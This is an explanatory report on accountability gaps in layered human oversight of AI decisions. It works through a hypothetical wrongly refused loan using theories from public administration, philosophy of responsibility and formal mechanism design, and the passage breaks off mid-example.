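# Accountability gaps in layered oversight of AI decisions, and how audit trails and escalation address them

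## What accountability means and how AI oversight is layered

Banks, hospitals and employers use AI systems to score loan applications, read scans and rank job candidates, and they often keep people in charge of the results. Someone checks the outputs, a manager or specialist checks that person's work, and compliance officers and regulators supervise less directly. In layered (or hierarchical) oversight, overseers check an AI system's decisions and other overseers check their work. An overseer here is a person whose job is to monitor the system and intervene in it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act calls for such people for high-risk systems.

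Layered oversight is meant to catch mistakes and to ensure that somebody answers for those that get through. Accountability can fail even when every overseer was in place. Sometimes an outcome calls for an answer but nobody can properly be made to give one. This is an accountability gap, though philosophers dispute when such gaps really exist. Sometimes the blame falls on a person who could have done nothing about the outcome. One proposed remedy is the decision audit trail, a record made at the time that lets others reconstruct and judge a decision. Another is the escalation protocol, a rule for when a decision must go to a higher authority, to whom, with what information and by when. Assessing what either could fix requires a fairly exact idea of what answering for a decision involves.

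### An actor and a forum

Much of the writing on AI borrows its definition of accountability from public administration. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines it as "a relationship between an actor and a forum". The actor must describe what they did and give reasons for it, the forum can question them and judge their conduct, and they may suffer consequences as a result. Mark Bovens needed a definition he could use to test whether European Union bodies were accountable to anyone. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or even a journalist.

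Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires that the actor could face consequences. Some think it is enough for the actor to report, justify and debate its conduct. Bovens requires at least the possibility of consequences, because without it the actor is only providing information. The consequences need not be formal. A minister may have to resign under an unwritten rule, and bad publicity can end a career. The forum also doesn't have to impose the consequences itself. An ombudsman, for example, usually cannot enforce a finding and depends on parliament to press the minister, who then presses the agency.

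This test excludes much of what people ordinarily call accountability. A lender that publishes its refusal rates is transparent, but it is not accountable for them unless a particular body examines the figures and can question the lender about them. Control is also broader than accountability. Orders, budgets and rules all direct people's conduct without requiring anyone to explain themselves afterwards. Likewise, a button that stops an AI system gives someone control over it without making anyone accountable.

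In a hierarchy, outsiders call the head of the organisation to account, the head calls the managers, and the managers call their staff. A middle manager is therefore a forum for the people below and an actor towards the people above. A forum can also hold the organisation to account as a single body, or hold each individual to account for their own contribution, as a medical tribunal does with a physician. Bovens thinks individual accountability is fairest when punishment is in question, since rank is a poor guide to what somebody did. It is also the hardest kind for outsiders, because they have to find out who did what.

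Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, cite a review of 217 articles on non-governmental organisations that found 113 different conceptions of accountability. They still find a common core across disciplines, close to the definition above, with phases of information, debate and judgement. They also note that the judgement can end in a remedy as well as a penalty. The forum may have the error corrected, order compensation or demand a change that prevents a repeat. Someone denied a loan by mistake may well care more about the correction than the punishment.

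Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) apply the definition to AI in *No One to Blame* and conclude that an AI system cannot be the actor. They argue that being accountable is a status that institutions confer, like a company directorship, on those whom they expect to justify their conduct, submit to judgement and bear the consequences. Nobody can sue or punish an AI system, or make it feel remorse. Cranefield and Oren are more hopeful about parts of the process. In their invented earthquake-relief scenario, robots explain to a human operator why supplies came late, and the operator changes the robots' rules. Cranefield and Oren also think that a software agent designed to avoid sanctions would respond to the threat of them. But changing a robot's rules does not compensate anyone, and people and organisations have to be the accountable actors for a refused loan or a missed diagnosis.

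### Cause, task, liability and blame

People often use "responsible" to mean "accountable", but the word has several other meanings. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) follows the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart in distinguishing four of them.

Causal responsibility is the loosest kind. An act counts as a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. It need not be the main cause. If a model's low score, a strict threshold and a clerk's approval were together enough to produce a refusal, and each was necessary, all three are causes. Causal responsibility does not by itself oblige anyone to explain the outcome. In an example Cranefield and Oren borrow from the accountability scholar Melvin Dubnick, two people meet on a bus because another passenger left the seat between them empty, and they later marry.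 The passenger helped bring about the marriage but will never have to account for it.

Role-responsibility is what a job description contains, the tasks and the moral or legal duties that go with them. It concerns what a person ought to do in the future. Porter and colleagues say such an assignment should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the support available and free of conflict with the person's other duties. In their view, an AI system can have tasks but not duties. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI, lists failures in which duties were assigned to nobody, assigned to more than one party or never communicated. Managers try to prevent such failures with a RACI matrix, a chart of who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each activity. Several people may be responsible for doing the work, but only one is accountable and has yes-or-no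 authority. The chart identifies that person but does not provide a forum for questioning them.

Someone who is legally liable can be punished or ordered to pay compensation. In common-law countries, a claim of negligence requires that the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. Under vicarious liability, however, an employer can be liable for an employee's wrong without having contributed to it. Someone can also be accountable without being liable. For example, a manager may have to justify a lawful decision to the board.

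Moral responsibility has two steps. An outcome is attributable to people who helped to cause it, could in practice have chosen otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. They deserve blame only if they also fell short of a duty or a standard of care. Porter and colleagues call this second step "moral accountability". The term can be confusing, because this step concerns what a person deserves, while Bovens's accountability concerns who can make that person explain. Some people deserve blame but will never face it in any forum, and someone without fault may still owe an explanation. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, hold that the latter is true of those who put AI agents to work.

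### The task layer and the three oversight layers

Research on human oversight starts from a different concern, the risk of harm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. "Deliberate" means that somebody assigned the role and trained people for it. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective if it makes harm rarer or less severe. That standard can mean anything from ensuring a safe handover to having a human and machine together outperform either alone.

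Their scheme begins with a task layer, which consists of the work itself, the AI system that does or supports it, any people who use the system, and the surrounding rules and procedures. In a hospital that uses AI to look for bleeding in head scans, the task layer contains the reading of the scans, the software, the radiologists and the clinical protocols. The oversight layer surrounds the task layer and has its own task, tools, staff and rules. In the hospital, a senior radiologist audits diagnoses, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, a change in the model's performance over time. The layers are made up of roles, so one person can work in both, as a radiologist does when using the software and rejecting its mistakes.

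Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs and can change or block them before they do harm. Systemic oversight looks at performance over many cases and can retrain the system or redesign the work around it. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual obligations. Each layer follows the same loop of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding whether to act, intervening, and then watching what the intervention changed.

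Their hiring example involves all three. An AI system transcribes recorded job interviews and gives each applicant a fit score from 0 to 100 per cent. Poor audio makes the transcription less accurate, and the errors get worse if the applicant's first language is not English.

- In real time, a hiring manager monitors the sound quality and the transcription error rate for each applicant, assesses whether they have distorted the score and decides whether to rely on it. The intervention is to ignore the score and assess the applicant independently.
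- At the systemic level, a technician monitors how scores shift between groups over time and assesses whether any benchmark is out of bounds. The technician can decide to warn the other layers or stop the scoring.
- Compliance officers monitor the problems that the other layers report, assess whether they amount to unfair treatment and decide what to do about them. They too can stop the scoring, and they suggest how to fix it.

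The layers here differ in what they look at, and rank has little to do with it. The technician is not the hiring manager's superior, and the group leader, who is, has no part in the oversight loop. The chain of command may therefore be separate from the layers. None of the loop's four steps requires overseers to justify themselves. In the hiring example, overseers document what they do by reporting to the other layers. This gives those layers information, but someone would still have to arrange for overseers to be questioned and judged, and to face consequences.

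### Why organisations add layers

The most obvious reason to layer oversight is that it requires different kinds of expertise. Few people can both recognize a good applicant and interpret a fairness metric. Some faults also cannot be seen in a single case. If a model slightly underrates one group, each score may look reasonable, and the bias shows only when scores are compared across many applicants.

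People struggle to pay attention to something that mostly goes right. Baum and colleagues describe how attention drifts and anomalies become familiar. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind will inevitably wander. A second layer of oversight gives an organisation another chance to notice what the first missed, provided its members are not watching the same screen in the same way.

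Reviewers also need independence, because people who built a model, or whose bonus depends on it, are poorly placed to find fault with it. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three US bank regulators issued in April 2026, recommends "effective challenge" by people with the expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to stay objective and the standing to get it changed. The guidance is not binding, and it excludes generative and agentic AI. It also puts less weight on a separate layer of review than its predecessor did. The law firm Orrick, in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), notes that the earlier text covered separate reporting lines and pay in detail, whereas the new one makes quality depend on the rigour of the review. That seems right but incomplete. A separate department can also approve a model without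 scrutiny, but it is easier to review a model rigorously when your own manager did not commission it.

The last reason is power. Sterz and colleagues argue that overseers need causal power over the system or its effects, adequate knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions and fitting intentions. A broken stop button, or an objection that the organisation ignores by default, gives them only a "pseudo-option". Stopping a whole system is disruptive, so organisations tend to reserve that decision for senior people. In the hospital, a radiologist can correct one report, but suspending the software for a whole class of diagnoses requires a clinical lead.

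Layered oversight is sensible, but it can split knowledge of a problem, the power to stop it and the duty to look for it among different people.

### A refused loan

In a hypothetical case, a lender uses an AI system from an outside supplier to score loan applications and refuse those below a threshold. A reviewer sees each refusal and either confirms it or objects. A manager hears the objections and can overturn a refusal. A risk committee sets the threshold, and last spring raised it from 600 points to 620 to reduce losses.

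A self-employed electrician applies for a loan. The business is sound, but its income varies over the year. The supplier trained the model mostly on salaried borrowers, and the model marks applicants down heavily for uneven income. The application scores 612. The system refuses it and the reviewer confirms the refusal, although the electrician would have repaid the loan.

| Party | Knew | Could do | Had the job of |
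|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | The application, the score, the threshold and the stated reason, "irregular income"; nothing about the training data | Confirm or object, with about six minutes for each file; could not approve a loan | Checking refusals for errors |
| Manager | Nothing about this application, since no objection arrived | Overturn a refusal after an objection | Ruling on objections |
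| Risk committee | Monthly totals of refusals and defaults; no single files | Move the threshold or suspend the model | Keeping losses within the board's limit |
| Supplier | That the training data held few self-employed borrowers; nothing about this application | Retrain the model or warn the lender | Delivering a model that met the accuracy target in the contract |

The reviewer and the manager belong to real-time oversight, and the committee belongs to systemic oversight. No compliance officer is involved, because nobody has reported a problem. The supplier is outside the lender's layers of oversight and treats its training data as a trade secret. The Federal Reserve guidance warns that banks may not receive the code, data or methodology behind a vendor's model, but it still counts validating and monitoring the model as sound practice.

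The score, the threshold and the reviewer's confirmation all helped to cause the refusal. The application would have passed at the old threshold. If the reviewer had objected, the file would at least have gone to the manager, who did everything the job required and never heard of the electrician. The committee and the supplier both met their targets. The reviewer had the file and the duty to check it, but not the one fact that would have explained the score. The lender chose the supplier, wrote the job descriptions and set the pace of six minutes a file. The electrician has a refusal letter and can complain, but it is not yet clear which of these parties would have to answer, or to whom.

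## What counts as an accountability gap

If the lender ignores the electrician's complaint, that is evasion, and a court or regulator may be able to end it. An accountability gap is a harder problem because there is nobody they could properly require to explain the decision. Philosophers usually write about a "responsibility gap", by which most mean that nobody deserves blame. Several of their disagreements look different once one separates blame from the duty to explain.

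### Matthias's argument

The term comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), a paper about machines that keep learning while in use. Andreas Matthias's argument has four steps:

1. People can properly answer for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could choose between courses of action.
2. Nobody has that knowledge and control over what a learning system does.
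3. So nobody can properly answer for what it does.
4. Yet when it does harm, somebody should.

People assign responsibility for ordinary machines according to who controls them. A manual passes control from the manufacturer to the operator by describing what the machine will do. Someone who burns down a house while using a candle in the normal way is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

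To show how learning breaks this link, Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that photographs the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was, and uses these records to steer. It falls into a hole, although the operator on Earth gave no command to go there. The programmer had chosen a suitable algorithm and made no mistakes, and the vehicle was acting on data it had gathered after landing. In another example, a lift that learns an office tower's traffic patterns leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer might be able to prove that waiting times will eventually approach the minimum, but could not have predicted this wait. Matthias doubts that better engineering would help, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors, and because a neural network stores what it has learned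 across many numerical weights, so people can find out what it knows only by testing its behaviour.

The claim that somebody should answer gets the least support. Matthias also describes a vehicle that falls into a hole during a sandstorm while a technician steers it from Earth, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. Nobody is responsible, society bears the loss, and Matthias does not object. So the absence of a responsible person is not enough to make a gap. Learning machines differ, in his view, because people increasingly depend on them and will not give them up. Harms that nobody can answer for would then become common enough to threaten both the moral framework of society and the basis of liability law.

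### Liability without control

The law often makes people pay for harms they neither controlled nor foresaw. Employers can be vicariously liable for what their employees do, and strict liability applies however careful someone was. John Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), thinks such rules could fill any gap in compensation. A negligence claim usually fails if the defendant could not reasonably have foreseen the injury, and the maker of a learning system may be able to show this. Strict and vicarious liability remove this defence, and a social insurance fund could pay victims without any claim against the maker. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, proposes extending strict liability to criminal law, for users of AI agents where the risk is common knowledge and for developers where the harm is to the public.

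This defeats Matthias's argument only if answering for something means paying for it. A fund could compensate every borrower the lender wrongly refused, and nobody would have to find out why the model penalises uneven income. But the law could also make the lender explain itself whether or not it was at fault. Accountability in Bovens's sense does not require the actor to have controlled every result. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which hides that his requirement of control is much more convincing for blame than for accountability.

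### The choice to deploy

Nobody at the lender could have known in advance that the model would refuse the electrician, but the risk committee surely knew that it would refuse some people who would have repaid, and chose to use it anyway. Why isn't that enough to make the committee accountable for this refusal?

Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without a proper warning, but he treats this as separate from responsibility for the particular wait. He does not think statistics on lifts' overall performance can settle who answers for one failure. There may also be no safer product to sell. His example is software that looks for lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. Its designers adjusted it to give false alarms rather than miss a cancer, and requiring an expert to check every result would defeat its purpose. When the limits of such a system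 are known, Matthias says, society as a whole has decided that the benefits outweigh the risks.

That reply fits a remote clinic better than the lender. The lender could have sent applicants with uneven incomes to a human underwriter. Its model also stays fixed until somebody retrains it, so the supplier could have tested it on self-employed borrowers before selling it. And a committee, not society, chose the threshold of 620 points.

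Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, makes the objection more general. If an engineer builds an autonomous vehicle and deploys it without trying to anticipate the risks, and it injures bystanders, the engineer is plainly responsible, even though he could not predict what the vehicle would do. Königs concludes that a system's autonomy never excuses negligence, recklessness or malice. A gap could then arise only where everyone took due care, and he criticizes believers in gaps for not specifying when a system's autonomy would excuse people who did.

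Others think that blameless accidents of this kind are nothing new. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller point out that society accepts that bridges sometimes collapse even when everyone took reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, reply that engineers have settled standards of care for bridges, whereas the dispute over AI is largely about whether similar standards are possible. It is unclear, for example, how many self-employed borrowers a supplier has to test. Königs grants that such questions are hard, but argues that difficulty in judging people's conduct doesn't mean that nobody is responsible. He is probably right, though the difficulty is still serious for anyone who has to do the judging.

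### Whether gaps matter

Königs also doubts that a gap would do much harm. If gaps open only where everyone was careful, careless people still face blame, damages and punishment. This counts against the common fear that people who are safe from blame will stop taking care. The philosopher Robert Sparrow worries about autonomous weapons because he thinks respect for an enemy requires somebody to accept responsibility for killing them. Königs answers that an army can show respect in other ways, above all by doing everything it can to avoid killing civilians, which might even require autonomous weapons.

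Marc Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, objects that a responsibility gap that nobody need care about makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers no one. This is mainly a point about words. Königs had already said that if the definition of a gap includes the need for someone to answer, then his claim is that no gaps exist.

Königs's argument about incentives is more vulnerable. People take care partly because they expect others to notice if they don't. He admits that some careful people will be blamed and some careless ones won't, and that the novelty of AI may make such mistakes more common. If nobody can reconstruct what a supplier knew, the supplier has little to fear, even if it deserves blame. Königs also defines responsibility as deserving blame or praise, but the electrician may have good reason to want an explanation and a corrected decision even if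 nobody is to blame.

### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that Matthias identified only one of at least four gaps, the culpability gap, in which harm occurs and nobody deserves blame for it. In their example, an automated car has an avoidable crash. The driver, the carmaker, its software suppliers, the other drivers whose data went into the system and the agencies that set standards and license drivers all play a part, but none could have predicted or prevented the crash alone.

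In a moral accountability gap, people can no longer explain their conduct to each other. For example, a doctor who relies on a diagnostic system may be unable to explain the diagnosis to a patient. Porter and colleagues use "moral accountability" to mean deserving blame, but the gap described here can exist when nobody is at fault. Secrecy can cause this gap as easily as an opaque model can. The lender's reviewer could not have explained even a score from a simple formula if the supplier kept that formula secret.

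A public accountability gap arises when public bodies cannot explain their decisions to a public forum. Officials who dealt with citizens face to face used to have considerable discretion. Automation moves much of it to programmers and data analysts, whose work is harder to scrutinise and who often work for private companies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite US states where contractors could not or would not explain why their welfare systems had made mistakes.

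The active responsibility gap arises before anything has gone wrong, when the people who build or use a system do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. One example is a technology manager who sincerely believes that a product benefits the public and that its effects on users' privacy are not the manager's concern.

The public accountability gap is closest to this report's subject because it uses Bovens's definition. Private organisations can have the same problem when a regulator or customer asks for an explanation. The active responsibility gap is more of a cause, since a supplier that considers fairness the lender's responsibility is unlikely to record what it knew about its training data. Outsourcing, trade secrets and poor training can therefore produce gaps even without machine learning.

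### The retribution gap and a test of it

Danaher describes a "retribution gap", which arises when people want to punish someone for harm caused by a robot but nobody deserves the punishment. He cites evidence that people readily see events as somebody's doing, punish those who break social norms even when doing so leaves them worse off, and match the punishment to how blameworthy the person seems. As robots do more, they will cause more harm. But a robot lacks the mental capacities that blame requires, and its makers may have neither intended the harm nor been reckless or grossly negligent about it. Money cannot close the gap, because retribution requires someone who deserves punishment.

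One proposal is to treat senior managers like military commanders, who answer for their troops. Danaher thinks this might work but could punish people who don't deserve it. His example is the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whose execution for his troops' crimes in the Philippines remains controversial because communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know what they were doing. A retributivist might object that in a retribution gap nobody who deserves punishment escapes it, so nothing has gone wrong. Danaher answers that the frustrated desire to punish is itself dangerous. People may find a scapegoat or lose trust in the courts, and companies may design robots that attract the blame.

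Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested how people assign responsibility in such a case. They recruited 398 people online in the United States, Japan and Germany and kept 307 after excluding those who failed an attention test, answered too quickly or were not native speakers. Participants read about a general who sends an aircraft to attack an enemy factory. The pilot instead bombs a column of surrendering soldiers and kills them all. About half the participants, assigned at random, read that the pilot was an experienced human, and the rest read that it was an AI system able to make its own decisions. They rated, from 1 to 7, how wrong the bombing was and how far the pilot and the general were causally and morally responsible.

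Participants judged the bombing about equally wrong whether the pilot was an AI or a human. They held the AI pilot less morally responsible than the human one, by 0.62 standard deviations in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany. But the AI's average responsibility rating was still above the middle of the scale in the United States and Germany, and not significantly different from the middle in Japan. Participants held the general more responsible for sending an AI than for sending a human, by between 0.58 and 0.73 standard deviations. When Kneer and Christen averaged the responsibility ratings of the pilot and the general, they found no significant difference between the AI and human versions in any country.

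People in the experiment shifted some responsibility up to the commander and assigned a good deal to a machine that no forum can call to account. They apparently did not conclude that there was less responsibility to assign. These results support Danaher's prediction that people will look for someone to blame, and his fear that some of the blame will be misplaced. The evidence for a desire to punish is weaker, because participants rated responsibility, not punishment. They also read only one story, about a war crime, whereas the electrician is more likely to want the loan than revenge.

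### Many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible.

The same gap can exist without machine learning. Suppose the lender replaces its model with a printed scorecard from the same supplier, on which a clerk adds up points for salary, savings and steady income. Anyone can now predict the score, but the electrician still gets 612, the reviewer still doesn't know why steady income counts for so much, and the committee still sees only monthly totals. Knowledge and power are still divided among different people. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, finds the same pattern behind badly designed organisations, where the people who knew about a defect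 may have lacked the power to fix it and those with the power may not have known about it.

Thompson rejects both letting a leader publicly "take responsibility" and blaming only the organisation. The leader seldom suffers much for it, and the gesture often ends the search for anyone else who was responsible. Blaming only the organisation makes all its members equally guilty or excuses them all. The commission that investigated the September 11 attacks deliberately avoided blaming individuals, and its report includes phrases such as "information was not shared". Thompson objects that nobody can tell from such phrases whose job to redesign.

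Looking at a smaller part of the failure often helps. Perhaps no individual caused the whole of an oil spill, but somebody skipped a safety precaution. Thompson adds that executives need not have foreseen a particular subordinate's mistake, because some kinds of fault are so common in organisations that any competent official should expect them. The same reasoning counts against Matthias. Nobody foresaw the electrician's refusal, but a model trained mostly on salaried borrowers can be expected to misjudge some self-employed ones. Thompson accepts that the harm may exceed what individuals can fairly be blamed for. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think that claims of a shortfall in principle are too quick. Formal models of responsibility make this dispute more precise.

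The writer and investment bank analyst Dan Davies has a related idea, the "accountability sink". This is a rule book, a set of best practices or a computer system that leaves nobody owning a decision and absorbs complaints about it. If the lender's call centre tells the electrician that the system refused the loan and that staff cannot change the result, the complaint stops there, and the people who set the threshold never learn of the mistake. With many hands, it is hard to divide responsibility among the contributors, whereas a sink can protect even a single, easily identified executive because complaints never reach them.

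### Four faults that look alike

People may say that "nobody is accountable" in at least four different situations. Small changes to the lender's case produce each of them.

| Fault | What happened at the lender | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is responsible | The supplier tested the model on self-employed borrowers and disclosed the results, the lender compared refusals across occupations, and the reviewer had plenty of time. The error got through anyway. | Anyone who fell short |
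| Several people are responsible | The supplier kept quiet about its training data, and the committee raised the threshold without asking whom it would affect. Each relied on the other to check. | Anyone who has to answer for the whole result |
| The wrong person gets the blame | The lender disciplines the reviewer, who had six minutes for the file and knew nothing about the training data. | A match between blame and power |
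| The evidence does not identify the responsible person | An analyst at the supplier warned about the data, and a manager decided to sell the model anyway. No record shows which manager. | Proof |

Philosophers would recognise a responsibility gap only where nobody is responsible. Even that is not an accountability gap if a regulator can still make the lender explain the refusal and correct it. Where several people are responsible, each can blame the others, a problem known as diffusion of responsibility. Blaming the reviewer is unfair and can end the investigation before anyone asks about the supplier. Researchers call this reviewer's position a moral crumple zone. Where there is no further evidence, Königs would insist that there is no gap because the manager exists and is responsible, but the electrician still gets no answer.

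The faults can occur together. In the original case, several parties probably share responsibility, but the reviewer is the most likely to be blamed because they handled the file last. Good records would help correct that and might identify the manager who approved the sale. If everyone took due care, there is no one at fault for records to identify, and someone will have to answer for the decision only if the lender or the law gave them that duty beforehand.

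## How chains of approval can leave nobody responsible

When the lender refused the electrician, the reviewer could object but not grant a loan, and the manager could grant one only after an objection. Thompson's problem of many hands arises easily under such rules. Pavel Naumov, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and several co-authors use mathematics to study which ways of dividing up a decision ensure that, if the result is bad, at least one person could have prevented it.

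### Who could have prevented the outcome

Naumov and his co-authors usually describe a decision process, or "mechanism", as a tree. At each branching point, one agent, which can be a person or an AI system, chooses which branch to take. Each path ends in an outcome, such as a loan or a refusal. In the simplest version, the agents act one at a time and everyone can see what has happened so far. A strategy specifies one agent's choice at every point that agent controls.

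An agent is counterfactually responsible for an outcome if, at some point on the path that led to it, the agent had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever everyone else did. An agent who could have prevented the outcome only with somebody else's help is not responsible in this sense.

The definition comes from a principle that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt discussed in 1969: people are morally responsible for what they have done "only if" they could have done otherwise. Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, acknowledge that Frankfurt himself constructed cases in which the principle fails. The formal definition also treats the power to do otherwise as sufficient for responsibility, whereas "only if" makes it a necessary condition. It is safer to read counterfactual responsibility as identifying who had the power to stop the outcome, leaving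 open whether they deserve blame or owe anyone an explanation.

### One objection or two

In the original case, the lender's process required two objections to overturn a refusal, one from the reviewer and then one from the manager. The reviewer confirmed the refusal of the electrician's loan, so it stood. The reviewer could not have guaranteed the loan by objecting, because the manager could have rejected the objection. The manager could not have guaranteed the loan either, because the file never reached the manager. Neither could have prevented the harm alone, so there is an accountability gap.

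Now suppose that one objection is enough to overturn the refusal. If the reviewer objects, the electrician gets the loan. If the reviewer confirms the refusal, the file goes to the manager, who can still grant the loan. Both confirm. Each could have prevented the refusal alone, so both are responsible for it, and the result is diffusion of responsibility.

The two rules trade places if the harmful decision is a loan that the borrower cannot repay.

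| Rule | What they did | Result | Who could have guaranteed the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two objections needed | Reviewer confirmed | Refusal | Nobody |
| Two objections needed | Reviewer objected, manager confirmed | Refusal | Manager |
| Two objections needed | Both objected | Loan | Both |
| One objection enough | Both confirmed | Refusal | Both |
| One objection enough | Reviewer confirmed, manager objected | Loan | Manager |
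| One objection enough | Reviewer objected | Loan | Nobody |

Any rule that requires two signatures has the same structure as the two-objection rule. Both people are responsible for what they sign, because either could have refused. But if the first person declines to sign, nobody is responsible for what then fails to happen. Naumov (2026), in *Responsible Mechanism Design*, gives the example of American nuclear missiles, which two officers launch by turning separate keys after the President has authorised the launch. If the missiles are launched, all three are responsible, since any of them could have prevented it. That seems appropriate for missiles, because a wrongful launch is much worse than a failure to launch. With loans, it is less obvious which mistake to guard against.

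Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, find the lender's gap in clemency decisions for prisoners on death row. In many US states, clemency requires the support of both a clemency board and the governor. Suppose the board turns down a petition, the state executes the prisoner, and a DNA test later shows that the prisoner was innocent. The board could not have saved the prisoner without the governor, and the governor could not overrule the board. The same gap arises, with the roles reversed, if the governor decides first.

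Changing the order does help in other cases. Naumov imagines two self-driving cars approaching a junction. They will collide if both slow down or both keep their speed. If they choose at the same moment, neither can guarantee safety. If one chooses first and transmits its choice, the other can always avoid the collision and is responsible if it doesn't. This works because the second car can correct for the first one's choice. The governor can't do this after the board has said no, and neither can the lender's manager after the reviewer has confirmed a refusal.

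### Why somebody has to be able to decide alone

Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, prove that when everyone has full information, a mechanism is free of gaps exactly when it is an "elected dictatorship", so under that condition the lender would need one to leave no gap for either result.

A dictator, in this sense, is an agent who can guarantee either outcome from some point onwards, whatever the others do. In an elected dictatorship, every path reaches a point where somebody is a dictator. Different paths can have different dictators, and other people's earlier choices may determine who it is. The lender would have an elected dictatorship if the reviewer sent each file to either the manager or an underwriter, and whoever received it could grant or refuse the loan alone.

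One half of the proof is easy. Anyone on the path who could have guaranteed either outcome could have guaranteed the one that didn't happen, and is therefore responsible for the one that did.

The other half starts from the fact that two people cannot both be able to guarantee opposite outcomes from the same point, because if both carried out their plans, the lender would have to grant the loan and refuse it. So if somebody can guarantee a loan and somebody can guarantee a refusal, they must be the same person, and that person is a dictator.

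Every path with no dictator anywhere on it has a first point at which somebody can guarantee an outcome. At the latest, this is the end of the path, where the result is fixed. Only one of the two outcomes can be guaranteed there, or there would be a dictator. If, for example, the manager can guarantee a refusal and the process has not ended, some next step must leave the manager still able to guarantee a refusal and nobody able to guarantee a loan. Otherwise, every step that preserved the manager's power to refuse would also let somebody guarantee a loan. That person would have to be the manager, who could then have guaranteed a loan one step earlier, but we know that nobody could.

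Repeating this step eventually leads to a refusal. Nobody could have guaranteed a loan at any point along the way, so nobody is responsible for the refusal and the mechanism has a gap. The same argument applies if loans and refusals are swapped.

The result holds only when there are two outcomes. Suppose the lender can also offer half the money, and the reviewer decides whether the manager will choose between the full loan and half of it, or between half and nothing. Whichever option the manager picks, they could have prevented it by picking the other. There is no gap, yet nobody is ever free to choose among all three outcomes. For decisions made with incomplete information, Naumov and Tao place the gap-free mechanisms strictly between a narrower and a broader version of elected dictatorship.

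### Avoiding shared responsibility

Diffusion of responsibility is no easier to remove. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) proves that if agents act in turn with full information, and no two of them are ever responsible for the same outcome, the decision mechanism must be an elected dictatorship. With only two agents, one must be a dictator from the start. This theorem holds for any number of outcomes.

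Their proof simplifies the tree as far as possible without changing what anyone can guarantee, for example by merging two consecutive decisions by the same agent. They show that in the smallest version of a mechanism without diffusion, whoever makes the last choice on any path can pick any outcome. Roughly, if an earlier agent could have ruled out an outcome that a later agent chose over an alternative, both would be responsible for it.

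An elected dictatorship can still have diffusion of responsibility. The US Congress, treated as a single agent, can guarantee that a bill fails by rejecting it, or that it becomes law by passing it and overriding any veto. But if the President vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override the veto, both are responsible for the bill's failure, because the President could have signed it and Congress could have overridden the veto.

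A majority vote by paper ballot is an exception to the theorem because the voters act at the same time. It has neither diffusion nor a dictator, but it avoids diffusion by creating a responsibility gap. If three people vote, no single vote guarantees either result, so none of the voters is counterfactually responsible for the outcome.

Responsibility can also fragment, so that different people are responsible for different features of an outcome. Braham and van Hees show in *Voids or Fragmentation* that, for a large class of situations, procedures without a dictator can rule out gaps only by allowing this fragmentation. Naumov illustrates it with an invented search for a researcher in AI ethics. An assistant draws up a shortlist that leaves out everyone with a background in ethics, and Naumov then picks a candidate from it who has no background in AI either. The assistant is responsible for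 the candidate's lack of a background in ethics, and Naumov for the lack of one in AI. The electrician could get similarly divided answers from the committee, which chose the threshold, and the supplier, which chose the training data.

### Counting only harmful outcomes

The gap theorem requires somebody to be responsible for every outcome, including the good ones. Most organisations need less than that, since nobody has to answer for a loan that the electrician repays. If wrongful refusals are the only harm that counts, the one-objection rule has no gap, even though it is not an elected dictatorship.

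Mohsen and Naumov therefore mark only some outcomes as harmful. They also let the process loop back on itself, as when a reviewer returns a file for more information, so their mechanisms are graphs that need not be trees.

In the first example, three factories must each dump waste into one of three lakes. Factory 1 can use lake A or B, factory 2 can use B or C, and factory 3 can use A or C. If two factories use the same lake, its fish die. Dead fish in any lake count as harm, because otherwise a factory could escape responsibility for one lake by endangering another.

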